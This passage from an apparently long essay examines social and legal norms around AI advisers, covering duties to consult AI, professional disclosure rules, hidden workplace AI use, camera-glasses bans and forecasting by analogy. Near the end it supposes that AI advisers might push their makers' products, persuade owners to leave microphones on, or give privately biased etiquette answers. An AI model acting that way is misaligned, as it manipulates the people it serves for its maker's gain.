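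The tug case is a weaker precedent for a duty to consult AI than it may seem. Hand stressed that a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and the only way to learn of some dangers. Tugs towing heavy barges also needed warnings more than most vessels because they could not manoeuvre easily. Hand found that some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no established custom of doing without them. The trial judge had gone further and considered their use almost universal.

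The cargo owners also had unusually good evidence that a radio would have made a difference. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a similar report. A patient suing a doctor for not consulting a chatbot would have to show what the chatbot would probably have answered, and that the doctor would have been right to believe it. This may be difficult if the chatbot gives different answers to the same question, or if the company has since replaced the model.

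Courts have occasionally applied Hand's reasoning to medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple, cheap and harmless pressure test for glaucoma, although eye doctors did not routinely test people of that age. Courts more often judge doctors by what other competent doctors do. Under that approach, doctors would probably have no duty to consult AI until many of them were already doing so.

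### What professionals have to disclose

Most professional rules about AI still concern how to use it safely, and they differ considerably between occupations.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) does not require lawyers to tell clients every time they use generative AI, but they must tell a client who asks. They also need informed consent before entering confidential information into a system that learns from what users type. The opinion adds that lawyers could conceivably have to use AI eventually to do some tasks competently. This is close to the reasoning in the tug case, but the duty is only a possible future one.

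Courts have mainly punished lawyers for failing to check what AI gave them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. Some American judges went further and ordered lawyers to disclose AI use. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that they had checked its output, but dropped the idea in 2024.

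Judges themselves have more freedom to keep quiet about using AI. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, allows them to use AI for tasks such as summarizing text but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. It also notes that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, chose to disclose in a published 2024 opinion that he had asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping.

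A California law in force since January 2025 requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A 2025 Texas law requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. That year Illinois barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients in therapy, but let them use it for administrative work.

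These rules most resemble those for calculators, allowing AI for some tasks and barring it from others. None of them creates a general duty to consult a chatbot. Patients and clients also receive different amounts of information about similar behaviour under these rules, which suggests that legislators and professional bodies have not agreed on what people are entitled to know.

Officials face pressure both to use AI and to avoid it. In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that civil servants should not spend time on tasks that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. But consulting AI can leave a more complete record of what an official didn't know than consulting a human adviser usually does. That same month, *New Scientist* published questions that Starmer's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear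 on, which it had obtained under freedom of information law.

### "We didn't vote for ChatGPT"

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often consulted ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused him in an editorial of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," and warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it.

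Kristersson's spokesman replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots. This addressed the worry about secrets but not Dignum's objection, which would apply even to a perfectly secure system. Swedes didn't vote for Kristersson's human advisers either, but a parliamentary committee can question an adviser, and a prime minister can dismiss one who gives bad advice. Still, asking a chatbot whether to think the complete opposite is a sensible way to get a second opinion, and a leader who hears only from loyal staff may need one. The criticism is evidence that some people thought it was wrong for a prime minister to consult chatbots, but not of what most Swedes thought.

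### Would a duty to consult weaken judgment?

Dignum's warning would matter more if professionals were expected to consult AI. A doctor who ignored a correct AI warning would struggle to defend the decision, while one who followed bad advice could say that everybody consulted the same system. Professionals who were expected only to consult AI could therefore find that, in practice, they had to follow its advice.

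This would waste much of the value of a second opinion. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each misdiagnose 10 per cent of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be wrong about only 1 per cent of patients, and the doctor can look more closely at the cases where they disagree. If the doctor always copies the AI, the error rate stays at 10 per cent, with no disagreements to investigate. If every doctor in the country copies it, they will all make the same mistakes.

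People who rely on AI may also lose the ability to disagree with it. In the high-school experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues described to parents, students with unrestricted AI did worse once they had to work without it. After years of consulting AI about every case, a doctor might no longer notice when it is wrong.

The main reply is that people can consult an adviser without deferring to it. The same research found little or no later harm from an AI tutor that helped students solve problems instead of giving them the answers. A hospital could similarly require doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the order Almog used in his picture task. Independence can also go too far, as it did when his workers rejected good advice to avoid looking unsure of themselves.

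The masters who took shelter in 1928 also consulted the morning forecast without deferring to it. It had predicted fair weather that night and only stronger wind the next day, and Hand doubted that it would have been decisive on its own. The first master to shelter also noticed that his barometer was falling. The others had heard the forecast too, but were partly following his example.

The reply is convincing where professionals form their own view first and can disagree with AI without being punished for it. It is less convincing where an employer mainly checks how often people use AI, because the easiest way to pass that check is to copy the AI's answers. Courts would also have to protect doctors who overrode the AI for good reasons but turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, a doctor worried about being sued would have good reason to follow advice she doubted.

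## What do the past cases predict for AI advisers?

Nobody knows yet whether doctors will have to consult AI, or whether dinner guests will have to take off their AI pendants. The telephone, caller ID, Google Glass and today's camera glasses offer some guidance, because people objected to them for reasons that also apply to AI advisers. The table compares these four cases with two kinds of AI adviser, one that someone consults privately by text and one that is always on.

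| Case | Who bears the cost | Can others see the use? | Can they refuse it? | What the user gains | What settled the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Companies charging a flat rate, and neighbours waiting for a shared line | Operators and neighbours could listen in | Hardly, since a neighbour could only wait or complain | A lot, especially in isolated homes | Callers kept chatting, and companies came to encourage it |
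| Caller ID | Callers who wanted to keep their numbers private | No | Yes, free of charge, on any call | A chance to screen calls | Free blocking, which became a national rule |
| Google Glass | Bystanders | They could see the device, but not always whether it was recording | Only by objecting, leaving or banning it from the premises | Little, for most owners | Google stopped selling it to consumers |
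| Current camera glasses | Bystanders | Often not | As with Glass, but only if they notice | A moderate amount, and a lot for some disabled people | Nothing yet |
| AI adviser consulted by text | Mostly the user, whose reputation may suffer | Rarely, unless the user mentions it | No, but it seldom affects them directly | Often a lot, depending on the task | Nothing yet |
| Always-on AI adviser | Everyone within earshot or view | Often not | Only if they know about it | Unproven | Nothing yet |

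The two kinds of AI adviser put different people at risk, so predictions about them have to come from different past cases. Someone who types a question at home mainly risks their own reputation, as people who gossiped on the telephone did, while someone who wears a listening pendant risks other people's privacy, as wearers of camera glasses do.

### Hidden or given up?

If consulting AI is useful, hard to detect and frowned upon, people will probably hide it more often than they give it up. Telephone users kept chatting after the companies told them to keep calls short, and some Amish people owned mobile phones that their churches forbade.

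This prediction would be wrong if AI companies' records showed use falling most where disapproval was strongest. Questionnaires alone cannot test it, because workers who have stopped using AI give the same answer as those who lie about using it.

Evidence from 2026 mostly fits the prediction. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employers. In the Gallup panel, 7 per cent of frequent users had almost stopped using AI by the next survey. These figures come from different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hiding AI use is more common than quitting.

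People may hide their AI use for a different reason than the prediction assumes. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*, reports Deloitte's finding that many workers keep quiet because they fear managers will decide that AI can do their jobs. Such workers might hide their AI use even in an office where everyone approved of it.

People may also use AI less if they cannot hide it. The freelancers in Almog's experiment relied on it somewhat less when an evaluator could see them do so. He cites a similar pattern in Senegal's taxi industry, where digital payments spread more slowly because they left a record that others could see. Some staff will therefore probably stop asking a chatbot questions if their employer logs every one. If the employer disapproves but cannot check, staff will probably hide their use instead.

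*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that by November some workers instead felt they had to show off their use of AI, and were lying about how much it had helped them. This does not contradict the prediction, which applies only where people disapprove of AI.

### The pub before the parliament

Anyone who runs a building can ban a device from it almost immediately, whereas a national ban usually requires legislation. Particular places will therefore probably restrict devices that sense other people before there is any general rejection of them. Beach resorts banned Kodak cameras, and casinos turned away Google Glass while it was still on sale.

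Camera glasses have followed this course so far. Constantin reports that a hacker conference, basketball arenas and a British pub chain joined the institutions restricting them within about two weeks in August 2026. Courts in England and Wales banned them the same month, although courtrooms do not usually allow cameras anyway, as Bonk (2026) notes in *England and Wales ban Meta Glasses from courtrooms*. Parvez (2026) reports in *Some places have already banned AI glasses* that the list was still growing in mid-November.

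Regulators have also distinguished between places where people might wear smart glasses. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026) identifies medical facilities, schools, changing rooms, swimming pools, beaches and toilets as especially sensitive. It also mentions a proposal in Hamburg to ban the glasses from public transport and swimming pools.

The British cinema restrictions are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem. The cinemas' trade association has the same chief executive as when it wrote its rule for Google Glass, so its response to Meta's glasses is partly a continuation of its response to Glass. We should not count the two as independent evidence.

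The prediction is also rather safe, because somebody would almost always ban the device from a building before there was a general ban. A harder test is whether most countries that restrict camera glasses by place in 2026 still allow the public to buy them at the end of 2028. The prediction would fail this test if the Dutch lawsuit succeeded and several other countries quickly ended sales too. It would also fail if consumers stopped buying the glasses in countries where few places had banned them.

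Rules about where people can use a device may work less well for always-on advisers. A guard can ask a visitor to hand over a pair of glasses, but may not notice a microphone in a badge or under a shirt. If venues cannot enforce their rules, people who object to the devices will have more reason to demand limits on what companies can sell.

### What makes an opt-out usable?

Disputes should be calmer and shorter when people have a free and usable way to refuse. The main evidence for this is caller ID. The FCC required telephone companies to offer blocking where they could, and in 1997 it prohibited local companies from passing on callers' numbers at all if their equipment could not block them. The rule cost the industry little because fewer than half of one per cent of American lines were on the affected equipment.

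An equivalent rule for AI advisers would prohibit a device from sensing people who had no way to refuse. This would be much harder to comply with, because a pendant has to pick up a stranger's voice before it can detect whether the stranger has refused, whereas a telephone exchange could identify the line a call came from and apply the caller's instruction before revealing anything.

Google Street View in Germany is a useful check from outside the four cases because it also involved a right to refuse. Germans could ask Google not to show their homes in the service's published street photographs. By October 2010 more than 244,000 had done so, out of nearly 8.5 million households in the 20 largest cities (DW, 2010). That is about 3 per cent, far below the half of Californian households that Givens expected to choose the strongest caller ID blocking.

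Even so, Google stopped updating its German Street View pictures. 9to5Google (2023) attributes this to so much blurring that the service had become almost useless. That is surprising if only 3 per cent of households objected, although one resident's request could affect a whole block of flats. Google began photographing again in June 2023 and still let owners ask for blurring. It said 91 per cent of people in its own survey rated Street View positively.

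The German dispute faded after people were able to opt out, as the prediction implies. But Google also stopped taking new pictures for years, which removed much of what people were arguing about, so the case supports the prediction only weakly. It also suggests that an opt-out can make a product less useful for everyone else even if few people opt out.

Bystanders have no comparable remedy against camera glasses. *Mind the Gap*, which surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China, found that only 41 per cent of bystanders and 35 per cent of wearers thought a recording light was sufficient. About 72 per cent of bystanders wanted a sound as well. It also examined ways for bystanders to refuse recording, such as gestures or special markers on their clothes, but these require people to prepare for cameras they may never encounter.

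According to the European Data Protection Board, European privacy law does not apply to wearers who record for purely personal purposes, such as showing a video to a friend. It does apply to wearers who post their videos publicly, and to companies that decide how to use the recordings. The board adds that these companies should not rely on wearers to tell bystanders what happens to their data.

EU governments are backing a change that would make it easier for companies to train AI on such recordings and would remove an unconditional right to object, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). If the prediction is right, the change should prolong the dispute. The prediction would be wrong if complaints died down while bystanders still could not refuse, or if complaints continued unabated after an easy, reliable opt-out became common.

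*Mind the Gap* gives some reason to doubt that complaints would die down as people got used to the glasses. Wearers who were more familiar with camera glasses worried less about privacy, but bystanders' concern was high at every level of familiarity. However, only 4.4 per cent of the bystanders, or about 13 people, had ever used such glasses. The study also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how anyone's opinion would change over ten years.

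Designers might reduce the need for refusal by recording less. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes MeMic, a wearable recorder that switches on only when its wearer speaks. In a study of 150 people who watched videos of it, this design scored better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear. MeMic still records anyone who talks over the wearer. It would also miss much of what an always-on adviser needs. For example, Ana's adviser could not remind her of Ben's plans if it had recorded only her half of the conversation.

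### Code before condolences

People will probably settle on different rules for different occasions, as they did for telephone calls and calculators. This is true of almost every tool, so a more informative prediction includes the order in which people will accept different uses. AI help with code and schedules will probably become ordinary before AI help with apologies and wedding vows, where the effort is part of the message. People will also probably accept camera glasses on the street before they accept them in a gym.

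The prediction would be wrong if people came to accept AI-written apologies while still looking down on colleagues who used AI for code, or if they judged every use alike.

The British experiments on love letters and code fit this order, and so does the survey in China. On average, wearers rated the reasonableness of recording with friends on the street at 5.9 out of 7, and of recording among strangers in a gym at 4.2. Bystanders' concern varied less, averaging 5.5 in the gym and 5.1 across all six settings, so they were fairly worried everywhere. Bystanders might therefore want much broader limits than wearers expect.

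In a work meeting, 35 per cent of bystanders said they would accept the recording without doing anything, compared with 10 to 15 per cent elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* suggests that employees may feel unable to object. If so, an office could appear to have a norm in favour of recording when its staff are only going along with their boss. Kim and colleagues found the reverse problem. Three of the eight people who wore Meta's glasses for a week hesitated to use them because of workplace norms. Neither employees' silence nor their reluctance to wear a device is a reliable guide to what their colleagues think.

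### Sixteen combinations, four cases

Four cases are not enough to show which features of a technology matter. Even if each of the four features in the table (who bears the cost, visibility, refusal and the user's gain) had only two possible values, there would be

2⁴ = 16

combinations. Four cases can cover at most four of them, and the dispute over camera glasses has no outcome yet. Caller ID differed from Glass in price and usefulness as well as in having an opt-out, so comparing the two cannot show how much the opt-out contributed.

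The cases are also well known because people argued about them, and this can make disapproval seem more powerful than it is. Suppose people resent 20 new devices, and half of all devices fail whether or not anyone resents them. Ten of the resented devices fail and ten succeed. If historians remember all ten failures but only two of the successes, because the complaints about the other eight faded, then 10 of the 12 remembered devices failed. Resentment would seem to cause failure even though it had no effect.

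Missing cases can also make public disapproval look less important than it was. A company may abandon a prototype because its staff expect the public to hate it, leaving no sales figures or angry newspaper columns. Such failures might be the best evidence that disapproval matters, but they are the hardest to find. Successful technologies that nobody objected to are missing too, because hardly anyone writes their history.

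We also knew how each dispute had turned out before trying to explain it. If caller ID had failed, it would probably now seem obvious that it failed because it revealed callers' numbers without asking them.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested how well people forecast from similar cases. Experts read short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a hostile takeover and two countries' dispute over a dam, and picked each outcome from a list of three to six. Experts who relied on their own judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, barely better than the 28 per cent expected from guessing.

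Other forecasts came from a more structured method. Experts listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each one was and matched its outcome to one of the options. The researchers then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when the expert thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

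Analogies helped, but forecasts based on them were still wrong more often than right. In one of the eight conflicts, a nurses' pay dispute, they were less accurate than unaided judgment. None of the conflicts was about whether the public would accept a technology, so forecasts about AI advisers could be more or less accurate than these.

Green and Armstrong suspect that people who forecast without such a method find one case that supports their view and stop looking. They describe how American officials approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the port of Milford Haven in Britain. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

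Camera glasses are the case most similar to always-on advisers, but they are a weak guide because nobody knows how the dispute over them will end. Google Glass, the next most similar case, suggests commercial failure, but Glass was also expensive and had few uses. For private consultation, the closest case is probably the telephone, which suggests that people will accept AI advisers. But a telephone call left no doubt about who was speaking, whereas people who receive an AI-written apology may wonder whose words they are reading.

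A better forecast would start with a much longer list of cases. Green and Armstrong describe how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was planning a school curriculum and expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked an experienced member to think of similar projects. About 40 per cent of those teams had given up, and the others had taken at least seven years; Kahneman's team took eight. The comparison was useful because it included the projects that failed. Nobody has a comparable list of information technologies that people once objected to.

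### Too early or too late

Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) argues that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and, by the time they are clear, hard to change.

While caller ID was still spreading, regulators were able to require phone companies to let callers hide their numbers for free. But even after the early arguments about the service, no one was prepared for automated calls with false numbers, which were much harder to stop.

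*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. It points out that Collingridge also criticized the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technologies controllable. One reasonable lesson is to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse. A pub that bans camera glasses can lift the ban a week later if it proves pointless, but a company that has collected five years of strangers' conversations cannot undo that as easily, even if it promises to delete them.

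AI advisers make late changes easier in one respect, because their makers can update them after people have started using them. When Meta wanted to stop people from drilling out the recording light on its glasses, it could send an update to pairs it had already sold. Telephone companies could not update a telephone on a kitchen wall. But a maker can also use an update to remove a protection from every device at once.

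### Where the comparison may break

Updates may also reopen disputes that people had settled. A family might agree to have an AI speaker in the kitchen because it only answers questions, then find after an update that it remembers conversations and offers advice unprompted. A text adviser could likewise become an always-on adviser without anyone buying a new device. After such an update, predictions based on camera glasses would apply instead of those based on the telephone. Under domestication theory, the household would have to negotiate again, but its guests might not know that anything had changed.

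Improvements in AI could also remove some objections. A doctor who disapproves of a colleague's reliance on AI because it makes mistakes may change her mind when it makes fewer. She would be responding to evidence that the tool had improved, so her change of mind would not show that a social norm had weakened.

The makers of AI advisers may also gain from what the advisers say. A telephone company in 1910 cared how often people called and how long they talked, but it gained nothing if a caller's sister recommended one doctor over another. The company that makes an AI adviser might gain if the adviser recommended the company's products, encouraged its owner to keep asking questions or persuaded her to leave the microphone on. People could therefore have good reason to distrust someone who follows AI advice, even if they don't think that person is lazy. We can't learn much about this kind of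 distrust from the older cases.

AI advisers can also influence what people think of them. Someone might ask a chatbot whether it would be rude to wear a recording pendant to a funeral, and treat its answer as a neutral description of good manners. Bell also tried to shape etiquette, through its essay contest and printed directories, but subscribers could see that Bell had printed the directory, and everyone got the same one. A chatbot can give each person a different answer in private, so a bias would be harder for other people to notice.

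Researchers could test for such a bias by asking several companies' chatbots and a representative sample of people the same etiquette questions. If the chatbots' answers were consistently more tolerant of AI than people's, their advice could gradually make AI more acceptable. Their advice might also reduce pluralistic ignorance if it accurately reported what most people thought. Either way, a later fall in disapproval would be weaker evidence that people had made up their own minds.

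The last difference is that far more people use AI than ever owned Google Glass. So few people owned Glass that most Americans could dislike it without disliking anyone they knew, whereas more than a billion people were using AI before they had agreed on when its use was proper. In Bicchieri's terms, many people already expect others to use AI but are unsure whether others approve. But disapproval does most to prevent adoption at an early stage, and private consultation is well past that stage. People are therefore unlikely to reject chatbots in general, as they did Google Glass, though they may still reject particular uses.

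Always-on advisers are still at that early stage. Few people have worn one, and most have never knowingly talked to someone who was wearing one. People who are familiar with chatbots might be more willing to try an always-on adviser, but they could also be more wary of a pendant, because they would know how much an AI system can work out from an ordinary conversation.
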